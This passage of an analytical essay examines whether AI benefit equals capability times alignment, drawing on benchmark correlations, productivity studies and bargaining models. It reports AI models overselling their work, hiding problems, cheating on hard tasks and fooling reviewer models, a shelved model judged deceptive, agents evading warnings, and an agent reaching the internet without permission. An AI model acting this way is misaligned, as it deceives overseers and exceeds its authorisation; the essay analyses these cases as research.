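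The manager still has to pick one schedule, so some trade-off is unavoidable. The objection is strongest when very little of one value is left, because a fixed rate for trading one value against another is most likely to be wrong then. The objection also partly applies to EigenBench, because it averages over a constitution's criteria to give each model one number.

### Do alignment tests measure capability by mistake?

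The product model also needs an alignment score that doesn't partly measure capability. In 2024, Ren and colleagues checked a range of safety benchmarks for this by comparing how chat models ranked on each benchmark with how they ranked on capability. A correlation near 1 means that the more capable models also score as safer, and a negative correlation means that they score as less safe.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
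|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so several of the safety tests tracked capability at least as closely as capability benchmarks do. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

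If an alignment test also rewards capability, multiplying its score by capability counts capability twice. Suppose systems with capabilities of 2 and 10 get alignment scores of 0.2 and 1 only because the stronger one writes better answers. The products are 0.4 and 10, so a system with five times the capability is credited with 25 times the benefit.

Small choices in how to score a test can decide whether its scores track accuracy. Ren and colleagues looked at calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One standard measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another, the root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score mixes calibration with how well a model separates right answers from wrong ones, so it rewards accuracy as well.

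A test that correlates highly with capability may still be a good test of alignment, because more capable models might really be better aligned. Perhaps developers who can afford more computing also spend more on alignment training. The study can't rule this out, because it only compared existing models. But the correlation puts the burden of proof on anyone who uses such a score as a factor separate from capability.

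The models in that study are also long out of date, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, the negative correlations suggest that tests of what a model tends to do overlap less with capability than tests of what it knows do.

EigenBench gives mixed evidence on whether alignment can be measured separately from capability. Chang and colleagues had 15 models judge one another's answers to hard science questions without an answer key, and the resulting ranking was only 12 swaps of neighbouring models away from the true one. They take this as a sign that the method works on traits with no right answer. But it also shows that peer judgement can pick up capability, so a high score for kindness might partly reflect fluent writing. In the experiment with the loving constitution, training moved one small model from last place to nearly first. This is more reassuring, because training a model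 to be loving is unlikely to have made it that much more capable.

### System cards and experience in use

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and how it behaved in tests. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from April 2026, contrasts the cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 with one researcher's experience of using the models. The cards would lead a reader to expect very well-aligned models, but the researcher found that the models often oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. On very difficult tasks, they quite commonly cheated without making this clear.

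The author suspects that training taught the models to appear successful, because graders can't easily check difficult work. Asking another copy of the model to review the work helped, but the reviewers were sometimes fooled. Runs that cheated got less done but looked better. An alignment score based on such reviews could rise while alignment fell, and EigenBench and many similar tests use models as judges.

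This is one person's impression, informed by conversations with others, and it includes no count of failures. The author often ran the models for long periods without supervision, on hard tasks whose results are difficult to check, and expects the problems to be much rarer in ordinary programming. This unusual use explains part of the gap between the cards and the author's experience. The author attributes another part to Anthropic tuning its models too closely to its own tests and internal use, and leaves the rest unexplained. The author also sees about a 70% chance that the problem will be greatly reduced within a year on tasks of similar relative difficulty, so the impression may already be less true of newer models.

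The most awkward problem for the product model is that the author often couldn't tell whether a failure was one of alignment or capability. A model that skips the hardest part of a project may have been unable to do it, or may not have really tried. Sometimes a follow-up question helps. When asked whether it had completed all the instructions, the model typically admitted at once that it hadn't. This suggests that it could have reported the gap unprompted, so its failure to do so looks like an alignment failure. But the admission doesn't show whether the model could have done the missing work, so we still don't know how much of the lost benefit to attribute to A and how much to C.

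### When a rough index is good enough

A defender of the product model can reply that people often make sensible decisions with imperfect scores. A teacher can use exam marks without believing that a pupil with 80 knows twice as much as one with 40. The reply is fair for decisions that don't depend on exact ratios.

Two systems are easiest to compare when one is both more capable and better aligned. That system has the higher product on any scale that keeps the scores positive and in the right order. A developer can also compare a system before and after a change that affects only alignment, as the researchers did with the loving version of Llama.

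A minimum standard doesn't need a ratio scale either. Gabriel distinguishes the minimalist aim of staying within some plausible scheme of human values and avoiding unsafe outcomes from the more ambitious aim of finding the best scheme. For the minimalist aim, a regulator could require a score above some level before release. The regulator would need to know from experience what tends to happen above and below that level, but not whether a score of 0.8 means twice as much alignment as 0.4.

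A change of scale is also unlikely to reverse the ranking of two systems when their products are far apart. A system with C = 10 and A = 0.8 ranks above one with C = 1 and A = 0.9 unless we raise the alignment scores to about the 20th power or move the zero above 0.79. For systems X and Y, raising the scores to the power of 1.4 or moving the zero up by 0.17 is enough to reverse the ranking. Anyone who uses the product to choose between two systems could first check whether a small change of scale would reverse their ranking, and ignore the ranking if it would.

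As Levine points out, Goodhart's law also applies to measures of values, so anyone who relies on an index should keep some of its tests out of training.

A rough index fails mostly on decisions that trade capability against alignment. Suppose a developer can raise a system's alignment from 0.80 to 0.85 by giving up 10% of its capability. With the original capability set to 1, the change lowers the product from 0.80 to 0.765 (0.9 × 0.85). If we square the alignment scores, which keeps them in the same order, the change instead raises the product from 0.640 to 0.650 (0.9 × 0.7225). To decide whether this alignment tax is worthwhile, the developer needs to know how much good each version would do, and a score that only ranks systems doesn't measure that.

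## Does a capable, aligned system always do good?

Even a perfect alignment score wouldn't show that a system does good, because the system can do exactly what its principal wants and still harm other people.

### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish two meanings of alignment in *Aligned with Whom?*. A system has direct alignment if its goals are consistent with its operator's, regardless of its effects on anyone else. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account everyone it affects. The two differ because of externalities, which are effects on people who neither agreed to them nor are compensated for them.

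Their example is Mark, who builds a recommendation system that maximises engagement on a social network but also makes politics more polarised. If the polarisation dismays Mark, the problem is direct alignment, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he finds out and keeps running it anyway, the problem is social alignment. The software and its effects are the same in both cases, so nobody could tell which problem it was by testing the software alone.

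Suppose, with invented numbers, that Mark's system has a capability of C = 10 and an alignment of 0.9 with Mark, so the product model gives a benefit of 9. If the polarisation harms 2,000 people by 0.01 units each, their total loss is 20 and the net benefit is −11. If Mark then makes the system perfectly aligned with him, his benefit rises to 10. But if polarisation grows in proportion to engagement, the total loss rises to about 22, so better direct alignment lowers the net benefit to about −12.

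The signed product can't reproduce this case either, because a system with C = 10 can't score below −10. The loss also depends on how many people the system affects. It would double if the system affected 4,000 people instead of 2,000, even though the software's capability and its alignment with Mark would be the same.

Externalities can also be good. Korinek and Balwit point out that a tool for scientific discovery may be worth far more to society than to its developer. If so, a formula based only on the developer's gain understates the benefit.

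### When an obedient system has a bad user

Misuse is the clearest case of direct alignment without social alignment. If a fraudster asks an AI system for fake letters from a bank, a system that serves its user faithfully will write them, and a more capable system will make them more convincing.

We could try to repair the formula with a third factor, u, for how well the user's own aims match everyone else's:

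V = C × A × u

where u runs from −1 to +1. With C = 10, A = 0.9 and a fairly public-spirited user (u = 0.8), the benefit is 7.2. With a fraudster (u = −0.5), it is −4.5, and perfect alignment with the fraudster would lower it to −5.

Multiplying by u is only an approximate repair. If A and u are cosines, a system with A = 0.9 points about 26 degrees away from what its user wants, and a user with u = 0.5 points 60 degrees away from what society wants. The system could then point anywhere from 34 to 86 degrees away from what society wants, depending on whether its errors move it toward society's aims or away from them. The cosine of that angle is therefore between 0.07 and 0.83. Multiplying A by u gives 0.45, which is right only if the system's errors move it neither toward society's aims nor away from them.

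Developers respond to misuse by making systems less obedient. Suppose 1,000 people use a system that does whatever they ask. Of these, 999 gain 1 unit of benefit each, and one commits a fraud that does 2,000 units of harm to its victims, so the total is −1,001. Now suppose the system has a 99% chance of refusing the fraud but also refuses 5% of harmless requests. The honest users gain about 949 units and the expected harm from fraud drops to 20. The expected total rises to about +929, so the system does much more good even though it is less aligned with its users.

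Korinek and Balwit similarly argue that society should impose some norms directly on AI systems instead of relying on operators to follow the law. This limits what an unethical company can do with its system, and can make the company easier to catch. For example, a regulator can test a lending algorithm for bias, which was hard to prove in individual loan officers.

Capability can also remove an unplanned safeguard. Surveillance used to take so much labour that governments reserved it for a few important targets, and a law against watching everyone would have been unnecessary. AI makes mass surveillance possible with far less labour. A system that does this work perfectly for a government has high capability and high direct alignment, and both may make the people it watches worse off.

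### Would aligned AI serve good ends?

Gabriel distinguishes six targets for alignment, most of which don't guarantee a benefit to anyone but the principal. Instructions, intentions and preferences belong to particular people, who may want nothing good for anyone else. Even a system that serves one person's real interests may harm other people in doing so.

In practice the gap may be smaller than this suggests. Most people who ask an AI system to translate a menu or fix a spreadsheet benefit without harming anyone. Any morality an AI system has must also ultimately come from people, so if the people who build and use it are decent, a system that obeys them should mostly do good. This argument addresses concerns about fraud well, but it is weaker on polarisation, which can result from millions of choices by people who mean no harm.

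A more pessimistic argument is that people will use aligned AI mainly to consume more. They already spend most of their income on themselves, their families and their friends, and an obedient AI system is much like extra income. Few customers would pay for an AI that worked for humanity at large, just as few employers would hire a worker who did. This consumption may also hurt those who have no say in it. Many people dislike the suffering of farm animals but still eat meat. If AI systems could suffer, and suffering made them more productive, their owners would be tempted to accept it too.

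One reply is that spending money on oneself isn't bad, and a world where everyone is rich and does so might be a very good one. Another is that people might run out of selfish wants once they are rich enough, and spend the rest of their money on moral aims. But people today are far richer than their ancestors, and it isn't obvious that they give away a larger share of their income. Some people may also want to buy an AI that restrains them, such as one that makes them stick to an exercise plan.

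The argument is a prediction about how people will behave, so evidence could support or contradict it. It doesn't show that misaligned AI would be better, since its goals might be worse than ordinary selfishness. But it gives a reason to doubt that V increases with A if A means alignment with the people who pay for the system.

### Compared with what, for whom and for how long?

A system's benefit is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Suppose new scheduling software improves the canteen's lunch by 9 units compared with having no software, and a rival product would improve it by 8. The benefit of the new software is 9 if the canteen would otherwise have had no software, but only 1 if it would have bought the rival product. Capability and alignment are the same in both cases, so no formula based only on them can give both answers.

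The total also depends on how we add up gains to different people. Economists do this with social welfare functions, which score each possible outcome for society as a whole. Korinek and Balwit describe three. One adds up everyone's consumption, another adds up everyone's utility, and the third, named after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the welfare of the worst-off person.

Suppose one AI system would leave three people with consumption of 100, 4 and 1, and another would leave each of them with 25. Total consumption is 105 under the first system and 75 under the second, so the first is better by that standard. But if each person's utility is the square root of their consumption, total utility is 13 under the first system and 15 under the second, so the second is better. The second is also better for the worst-off person, who has 25 instead of 1.

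People disagree about which function to use, and there is no general way to combine everyone's preferences into one complete and consistent ranking. Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a partial ranking, which includes only the comparisons that people broadly agree on. A system is socially aligned if it never goes against one of these. This standard works for ruling systems out, but it doesn't supply a value of V for the many cases where people disagree.

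Not every loss an AI system causes is a failure of social alignment. If a company's AI helps it win customers from a competitor, most societies accept the competitor's loss because competition is good for consumers. The system can therefore be socially aligned even if it does a lot of damage to that competitor.

Whether a system does good also depends on how many years we count. Suppose it brings a gain of 10 now and a loss of 1 every year from next year onward. After one year it is 9 ahead, so a study that ended then would show a clear benefit, but after 20 years it is 10 behind. Economists usually give later years less weight. If we divide each loss by 1.1 for every year of delay (a discount rate of 10%), all the future losses add up to 10 and the system breaks even. At a rate of 5%, they add up to 20, and the net benefit is −10.

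### Money or freedom

All of these calculations put benefit on a single scale. Money is the obvious and convenient choice, for instance what people would pay for a system minus what it costs them. But a rich person will pay more than a poor one for the same help, so measuring benefit in money tends to favour systems that serve the rich.

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, object to measuring benefit on a single scale, whether of money or utility, because it lets a gain in any part of life make up for a loss in any other. Levine gives a similar reason for not collapsing values into one number. London and Heidari build instead on the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in which "capability" means a person's real freedom to do and be things they have reason to value. This capability belongs on the benefit side of the equation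 and is separate from C, the capability of the AI.

Their model starts with a person's resources, x, which can include an AI system. What the person gets out of them also depends on personal characteristics, c, such as eyesight, and on the conditions of their society, s. If f is the way the person uses the resources, then what they manage to do and be is

b = f(x; s, c)

Each b is a list of what the person achieves in different parts of life. Their freedom is the set of all the lists they could achieve by choosing different resources and ways of using them.

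Suppose two older people each get the same voice assistant for ordering groceries. The first speaks clearly and lives where shops deliver. The second has impaired speech after a stroke and lives where no shops deliver. The assistant is equally capable and aligned in both homes, but it expands only the first person's freedom. A measure based on money might still count the two sales equally.

London and Heidari also hold that people have a right to a basic minimum in each of several parts of life. If the assistant saved its owner money but left them with no privacy at home, the savings wouldn't cancel the loss. They also count some apparent help as a wrong, including help that deceives people or makes decisions for them without justification.

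However, the approach often can't rank two systems. If one gives a person more mobility and the other gives them more contact with friends, neither set of options contains the other, so there is no single V for the product to equal. We could still test the formula on one part of life at a time, such as mobility, but even if it held for each part, we wouldn't know how to combine them.

### More code but not much more software

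Better performance at a task may not produce many more useful results, even when everyone agrees on what a useful result is. The best evidence comes from programming. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

The study covered tools that complete code as a developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that carry out a task on their own. It matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because developers from the same year might have been using AI privately. It compared each person's weekly output with their average in the 11 weeks before adoption. The main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial burst of experimenting was over.

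The table shows the estimated increases at six stages, from writing code to publishing a finished version. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request is a proposal to merge changes into a project.

| Stage | Code completion only | All three kinds of tool |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | about 1,630% |
| Files | 51% | about 290% |
| Commits | 36% | about 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | about 150% |
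| Projects | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | about 30% |

(The figure for releases leaves out the agents that work on their own, because they can't publish a release.)

Developers might adopt a tool just as they enter a busy period, which would exaggerate its effect. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, was followed by a rise of about 23%. The agents that work alongside developers raised commits by 109%, so busy periods are unlikely to explain most of that increase.

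More releases didn't clearly lead to more use either. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The new apps may be poor, or good ones may be hard to find among so many, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

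*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study of 160,097 developers published in *Science*, also found heavy use and a modest gain. AI wrote an estimated 29% of new Python functions in the United States, but raised developers' quarterly output of code by an estimated 3.6%. The 3.6% isn't directly comparable with the 180%, which applies to people who had adopted particular tools, including newer agents.

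These figures don't measure benefit itself. Demirer and colleagues had little data on quality and looked only at public projects, so they would have missed an improvement in the reliability of a company's internal software. The estimate for releases covers only the minority of developers who had published a release shortly before adopting a tool. Heavy use also isn't always good, as Mark's network shows.

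The study also didn't measure alignment. People may spend so long reviewing AI-written code partly because they can't trust it, in which case better alignment would preserve more of the gain. But even if the code were perfectly trustworthy, some of the later work would remain, such as deciding what to build and finding people who want it.

Performance and value also differ because standard tests cover only part of what people use AI for. In *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, Miller and Tang (2025) used a survey of Danish workers and over four million prompts to Anthropic's Claude. They sorted the most common work tasks into six uses: summarising, technical help, reviewing work, organising data, writing, and finding information.

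The benchmarks that AI companies reported covered only summarising, technical help and finding information. Miller and Tang found other benchmarks for writing, but no widely adopted ones for reviewing work or organising data. The lack of one for reviewing work is a large gap, because reviewing was relevant to about 59% of the use they analysed. Hardly any benchmark measured how much time or effort the AI saved its user.

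The classification depends on the two researchers' own judgement, and the prompts overrepresent programmers. Their survey of benchmarks also dates from the first half of 2025, and new ones have appeared since. Still, a value of C based on such tests could rise a lot without helping most people much more.

### Can extra factors save the formula?

A defender of the product model can say that it leaves out a few things and that we should simply add them:

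V = C × A × U

where U is how much use people make of the system. This worked for the canteen, where kitchen staff who ignored the schedule half the time halved its expected benefit. If researchers measure U separately, for example as the share of shifts on which staff follow the schedule, the longer formula makes a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

Working out U from the result instead would be circular, like defining alignment as benefit divided by capability. Suppose we use commits as a rough stand-in for C and releases for V, and assume that alignment didn't change. Commits rose to 2.8 times their previous level and releases to 1.3 times, so U must have fallen to 1.3/2.8, or about 46%, of its previous level. If releases had risen tenfold, we could just as easily have said that U more than tripled.

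The programming data also suggest that another multiplied factor is the wrong repair. Demirer and colleagues model each stage as a combination of the previous stage's output and human effort. How easily one can replace the other is the elasticity of substitution. It is 1 if the two multiply (with each raised to a fixed power), and 0 if people need them in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. Their best estimate is 0.25. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor g and human effort stays the same, the next stage grows by a factor of

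(0.75 × g⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

For code completion, lines of code rose by 228%, so g starts at 3.28. The formula then gives 1.54 for files, compared with 1.51 in the data. Applying it four more times gives 1.09 for releases, compared with 1.10 in the data.

Even if the number of lines grew without limit, the formula would give only about 9% more releases, because people would still have to do the rest of the work. With an elasticity of 1 and the same weights, the original increase in code would give 33% more releases, and releases could grow without limit as code increased. So a product greatly overstates the benefit of further gains in capability when human effort limits output.

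The close fit is less impressive than it looks, because Demirer and colleagues chose the two parameters to match these results. When they applied the formula to agents that work alongside developers, it underestimated growth in files, commits and pull requests. They think this is because agents also help directly with the later stages. If so, the ceiling will rise as AI takes over more of the work. It could also rise if companies reorganise. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports that Demirer advises using smaller teams and moving people to the stages where work piles up.

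Institutions are also hard to represent as a multiplied factor, because a factor of 0.5 would halve both the good and the harm. That might describe a ban that half of users obey, but a well-designed law or tax reduces the harm much more than the good. If Mark had to pay for the polarisation his system caused, he would have a reason to find a version that caused less, even if it reduced engagement. To represent this, the formula needs a separate term for harm.

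The other way to fix the formula is to widen A until it means social alignment. Mark's system would then get a low alignment score, so its calculated benefit would no longer be high. But to calculate that score, somebody would have to know how the system affects everyone, including people who never use it, and decide how to weigh their losses against Mark's gain. Measuring V consists mostly of these same steps. If they instead derive the score from the final benefit, the formula becomes circular.

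If alignment included a system's effects on society, it would no longer be a property of the system alone. The same software could score high in a country with strong privacy laws and low in one without them, or lose its alignment as soon as a government repealed a law. Developers can test before release whether a system follows instructions and refuses to help with fraud, but they can't test in the same way whether millions of people will become more polarised over ten years of using it.

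## Which other models relate benefit to capability and alignment?

A formula with a broader A or more factors still multiplies capability by alignment. Other models combine them differently, and each fits some situations better than the product does.

### When error and bias add up

Suppose the canteen's software decides how many lunches to cook, and that it has two faults. Its forecasts miss in both directions, by a random error e with an average of zero and a variance of s². It also cooks b lunches too many on purpose, because the catering company earns more that way. If the cost of a mistake grows with its square, then

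loss = (b + e)² = b² + 2be + e²

expected loss = b² + s²

because e averages zero and the middle term drops out. Capability here means a small s and alignment means a small b, so the two contributions add.

With s = 10 and b = 5, the expected loss is 125. Removing the bias reduces the loss by 25 whatever the value of s, while under the product model it would add more benefit in a better forecaster. Benefit can also be negative. If the manager's own guesses had no bias and a variance of 400, the software's benefit would be 400 − s² − b², which is −225 when s = 0 and b = 25. But a smaller s always increases the benefit, so in this model a more capable system never does more harm.

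This model best fits tasks where the system picks a quantity and small errors do little harm, such as ordering stock, valuing a house or forecasting electricity demand. The system can only output a number, so extra skill gives it no new ways to do damage. The model fails when skill makes the bias larger. For example, if the manager rejects any order that looks padded, less capable software may get 5 extra lunches approved, while more capable software may get 25.

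The result also depends on squaring the errors. Suppose the loss is instead the number of wasted or missing lunches, and the errors follow a normal distribution. Removing a bias of 5 then saves an average of about 1.0 lunch when s = 10 and 4.2 when s = 1. Alignment is therefore worth more in the more accurate system, as it is when benefit equals capability times alignment.

A fixed bias with a squared loss is best known from *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. In their model, an expert advises a decision-maker who wants something slightly different, knows about the expert's bias, and discounts the advice. In their main example, the right answer is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the expert knows it exactly but wants the decision to be higher by b. If b is 0.1, the expert can credibly convey at most whether the answer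 is above or below 0.3. The expected loss is then 0.031, compared with 0.01 if the decision-maker let the expert decide. If b is 0.3, the expert can't credibly convey anything. So once people can react to a system's bias, alignment determines how much of its knowledge they can use, and the effects of capability and alignment no longer simply add.

### A bar that alignment has to clear

A restaurant that fails its hygiene inspection can't open, however good the food is. In the threshold model, alignment works like the inspection:

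V = C if A ≥ A₀, and V = 0 otherwise

where A₀ is the bar. Below the bar, extra capability adds nothing, and above it, extra alignment adds nothing. The zero comes from the developer's decision to withhold the system, so this is really a model of a release policy.

OpenAI did something like this in September 2026. On the 28th it announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for launch in October. According to Rai, OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and reporting its work. A day later the company released GPT-6.1 Sol, a mid-range model (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*).

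Under the product model, replacing GPT-6 Astra with this more capable but less obedient model could have increased benefit. If capability rose from 10 to 12 while alignment fell from 0.9 to 0.8, benefit would rise from 9 to 9.6. If benefit instead required alignment of at least 0.85, it would drop to zero.

The bar doesn't seem to have been one score for every model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* advertises a system that nearly matches GPT-6 Astra, the flagship at the time, for a fifth of the price. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* gives two of its safety results:

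| Test | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in a computer-use stress test | 17.4% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Attempts to get around warnings | 64.4% | 23.5% | 17.4% |

The Astra in this comparison appears to be the GPT-6 version already on sale, so the figures don't cover the shelved model. OpenAI released the cheaper model even though its results were worse than the flagship's. Perhaps OpenAI accepts worse results from less capable models, or perhaps it compares each model with its predecessor, since GPT-6.1 Sol improved on GPT-6 Sol, while Rai reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than the previous Astra.

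The next release suggests neither rule is strict. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Its alignment scores were mostly similar to those of the weaker GPT-6, so OpenAI apparently didn't require a stronger model to score better. It was also worse at reporting obstacles, although poor reporting was one of the two stated reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. But in passages thezvi quotes from the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI describes its safeguards for the release as its strongest yet. OpenAI may therefore consider alignment and safeguards together when deciding whether to release a model.

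In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Carlsmith also holds that benefits cannot make up for a failure of safety. He defines Safety as avoiding a scenario in which AI systems that nobody intended to seek power end up as the dominant actors on the planet, and Benefits as gaining access to most of the good that superintelligent AI could do. If Safety fails, we have failed on the alignment problem. Safety without Benefits is "costly non-failure", and both together are "victory". He hopes for victory but would accept costly non-failure if necessary.

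This isn't quite the threshold model, because a loss of control is far worse than the zero benefit of an unreleased system. The two goals also affect each other. The benefit Carlsmith cares most about is safe superintelligent help with making later systems safe, so giving up the benefits now could make a disaster more likely later. He points out that we currently have Safety without Benefits, and the danger hasn't gone away. He leaves open how hard to pursue Benefits when doing so puts Safety at risk, and therefore where the threshold should be.

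In the benefit-minus-harm model, a system breaks even at A = C/(C + 5), so a fixed alignment threshold of 0.8 is right only at C = 20. That threshold would block a system with capability 2 and alignment 0.5, which would do 0.6 of net good, and allow one with capability 50 and alignment 0.85, which would do 32.5 of net harm. The threshold should therefore rise with capability if harm grows faster than benefit, but a fixed threshold is fine if they grow at the same rate, as in the signed product.

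Breaking even is too low a standard when a decent system is already available. Suppose people are using a system with C = 10 and an alignment of 0.9, which has a net benefit of 7 in the benefit-minus-harm model. A successor with C = 20 needs an alignment of 0.87 to match that, and one with C = 50 needs 0.92. A rule that alignment must never fall from one model to the next would therefore be slightly too strict for small increases in capability and too lenient for large ones.

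Another weakness of requiring a minimum test score is that developers can keep trying until a version passes. Suppose a model's true alignment is 0.75, the minimum score is 0.8, and the test has a typical error of 0.05. One version has about a 16% chance of passing by luck. If the developer trains ten such versions and tests each independently, the chance that at least one passes is 82%.

A score of zero for a withheld system is also too generous, since systems can do harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Hindustan Times reports that in September another OpenAI agent reached the internet without permission and ran for about two and a half hours, although monitoring caught it quickly. Withholding a system also doesn't stop competitors from releasing theirs. Carlsmith asks that safety demand few enough resources, given the actual competition, that no loss of control results.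 A company with a high bar for release doesn't achieve that alone if a careless rival releases an equally powerful system.

Carlsmith also describes a middle course where people build superintelligent agents but use them only for certain tasks, such as mathematical research, or only under severe restrictions. In the threshold model, each use would then have its own threshold. That seems sensible, since software that isn't fit to order a city's food might still be fit to plan one canteen's lunches.

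### The smaller of the two scores

Suppose the canteen has ten shifts a week. The software is able to run all ten, but the manager can safely hand over only two, so it runs two. More skill wouldn't change that. If it were able to run only two, more trust wouldn't change it either. In this weakest-link model,

V = min(C/10, A)

where dividing by 10 puts capability on the same 0-to-1 scale as alignment. Improving the larger score is worth nothing. For the weak, badly aligned test system, which scores 0.2 on both, even a rise in alignment to 0.9 adds nothing, because capability is still 0.2. The product would credit the same change with a gain of 1.4.

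Some earlier evidence takes this form. The bound Aouad and colleagues derived for learning from human feedback depends on whichever is scarcer, feedback or optimisation, but these are inputs to training rather than capability and alignment themselves.

The weakest-link model's results depend on how capability and alignment are put on a common scale. If we divide capability by 20 instead of 10, the strong, well-aligned system goes from min(1, 0.9) to min(0.5, 0.9). Its weakest link changes from alignment to capability, so a developer who followed the model would move all their effort to capability just because the units changed. Changing the units doesn't affect how systems rank by capability times alignment.

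The formula also doesn't account for harm. It assumes that the manager hands over only the safe shifts. If she hands over eight when only two are safe, six may go wrong, and she is more likely to hand over all eight to a more capable system.

We don't have to choose between a strict minimum and a product. Let c be C/10. The formula

V = ((c^r + A^r)/2)^(1/r)

gives the plain average when r = 1. As r approaches 0 it approaches √(c × A), which ranks systems exactly as the product does, and when r is very negative it is close to the minimum. For the weak, well-aligned system, with c = 0.2 and A = 0.9, these values are 0.55, 0.42 and 0.2. At r = −3, which corresponds to the elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for programming, it is 0.25. Researchers with a good measure of benefit could estimate r instead of arguing about it. No value of r makes the benefit negative, though.

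### What people get when they have to bargain

So far the developer has decided what happens to the system. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, considers a future in which humanity and AI are two parties dividing one stock of resources. The paper examines the hope that people and AI will need each other, so that the relationship stays good for both whatever the AI wants. It has six main parameters:

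| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| κ, capability | How much of its own goal the AI achieves per unit of resources |
| θ, independence | The fraction of its productivity the AI keeps without human help |
| δ, cost of conflict to people | The fraction of their pre-AI welfare that people lose if bargaining fails |
| γ, cost of conflict to the AI | What the AI loses if bargaining fails, as a fraction of its maximum output |
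| p, bargaining power | The AI's advantage in patience, speed and commitment |
| α, alignment | The weight the AI gives to human welfare instead of its own goal |

The AI's payoff is (1 − α) times its goal output plus α times human welfare. Alignment is therefore the weight α rather than a probability or a cosine, so an α of 0.9 needn't match an A of 0.9.

People who receive a share x of the resources have a welfare of 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive resources are when people use them. Before AI, people have all the resources and s = 1, so their welfare is 0.63. If AI raises s to 4, people need only a quarter of the resources to be as well off as before.

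An AI with no alignment gives people resources only to keep up its own productivity, so it will never give more than 1 − θ, the part of its output that depends on them. Exchange can leave people better off only while θ is below 0.75, whatever the AI's capability, and even then it may not. If keeping the workforce going takes 10% of the resources, an AI with nearly all the bargaining power will give people 10%, for a welfare of 0.33. They accept because, with δ = 0.5, refusing would leave them with 0.32. People lose about half of what they had, without any conflict.

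People also have leverage if they can threaten the AI with damage. Once it is fully independent, they would have to threaten more than a quarter of its maximum output to keep their old standard of living. A fixed amount of damage is a smaller fraction of the AI's output as that output grows, so this leverage also shrinks unless people's ability to do damage grows as fast.

After that, only alignment is left. Leaving people a quarter of the resources costs the AI 0.25κ of its goal, which it weights by 1 − α, and gains it 0.63 of human welfare, which it weights by α. For the AI to come out ahead,

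α × 0.63 > (1 − α) × 0.25κ

The requirement is stricter if the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, because it then picks the share it likes best. With these numbers, Mohseni's formulas give:

| Capability, κ | Minimum alignment under any bargain | Alignment needed if the AI has all the power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.975 | 0.985 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

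The last column is κ/(κ + 1.47), which has the same form as the break-even point C/(C + 5) in the benefit-minus-harm model, but for a different reason. In that model, a more capable system's failures do more damage. Here the AI follows its preferences exactly, but the more capable it is, the more it gives up by leaving things to people.

In this model, people's welfare can fall even as the product of capability and alignment rises. Suppose an independent AI has α = 0.9 and nearly all the bargaining power. At κ = 10, it gives people 32% of the resources, and their welfare is 0.72, which is better than before AI. At κ = 100, with the same alignment, the product is ten times as large, but the AI prefers to give people nothing. Bargaining fails, and their welfare drops to 0.32.

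All of this relies on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. As capability rises, the value the AI gets from one more unit of resources must grow without limit relative to the value people would get from that unit when they have just enough to restore their old welfare. If the AI's goals can be satisfied, the required alignment levels off below 1. It also levels off if technology reduces the resources people need as fast as capability rises. For example, if κ rises from 10 to 100 while s rises from 4 to 40, people need only a fortieth of the resources, and the required alignment stays at 0.87.

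It is hard to say which is more likely. Mohseni argues that people will always need some land, food and energy, while an open-ended goal can use any amount of resources. That is a fair point about a maximiser, but nobody has shown that future AI systems will have open-ended goals. The specific numbers also mean little, as Mohseni acknowledges. If we measured the AI's output in units a tenth the size, κ would rise from 10 to 100 and the required alignment from 0.87 to 0.985. The only result that doesn't depend on the units is that the required alignment approaches 1 as κ grows.

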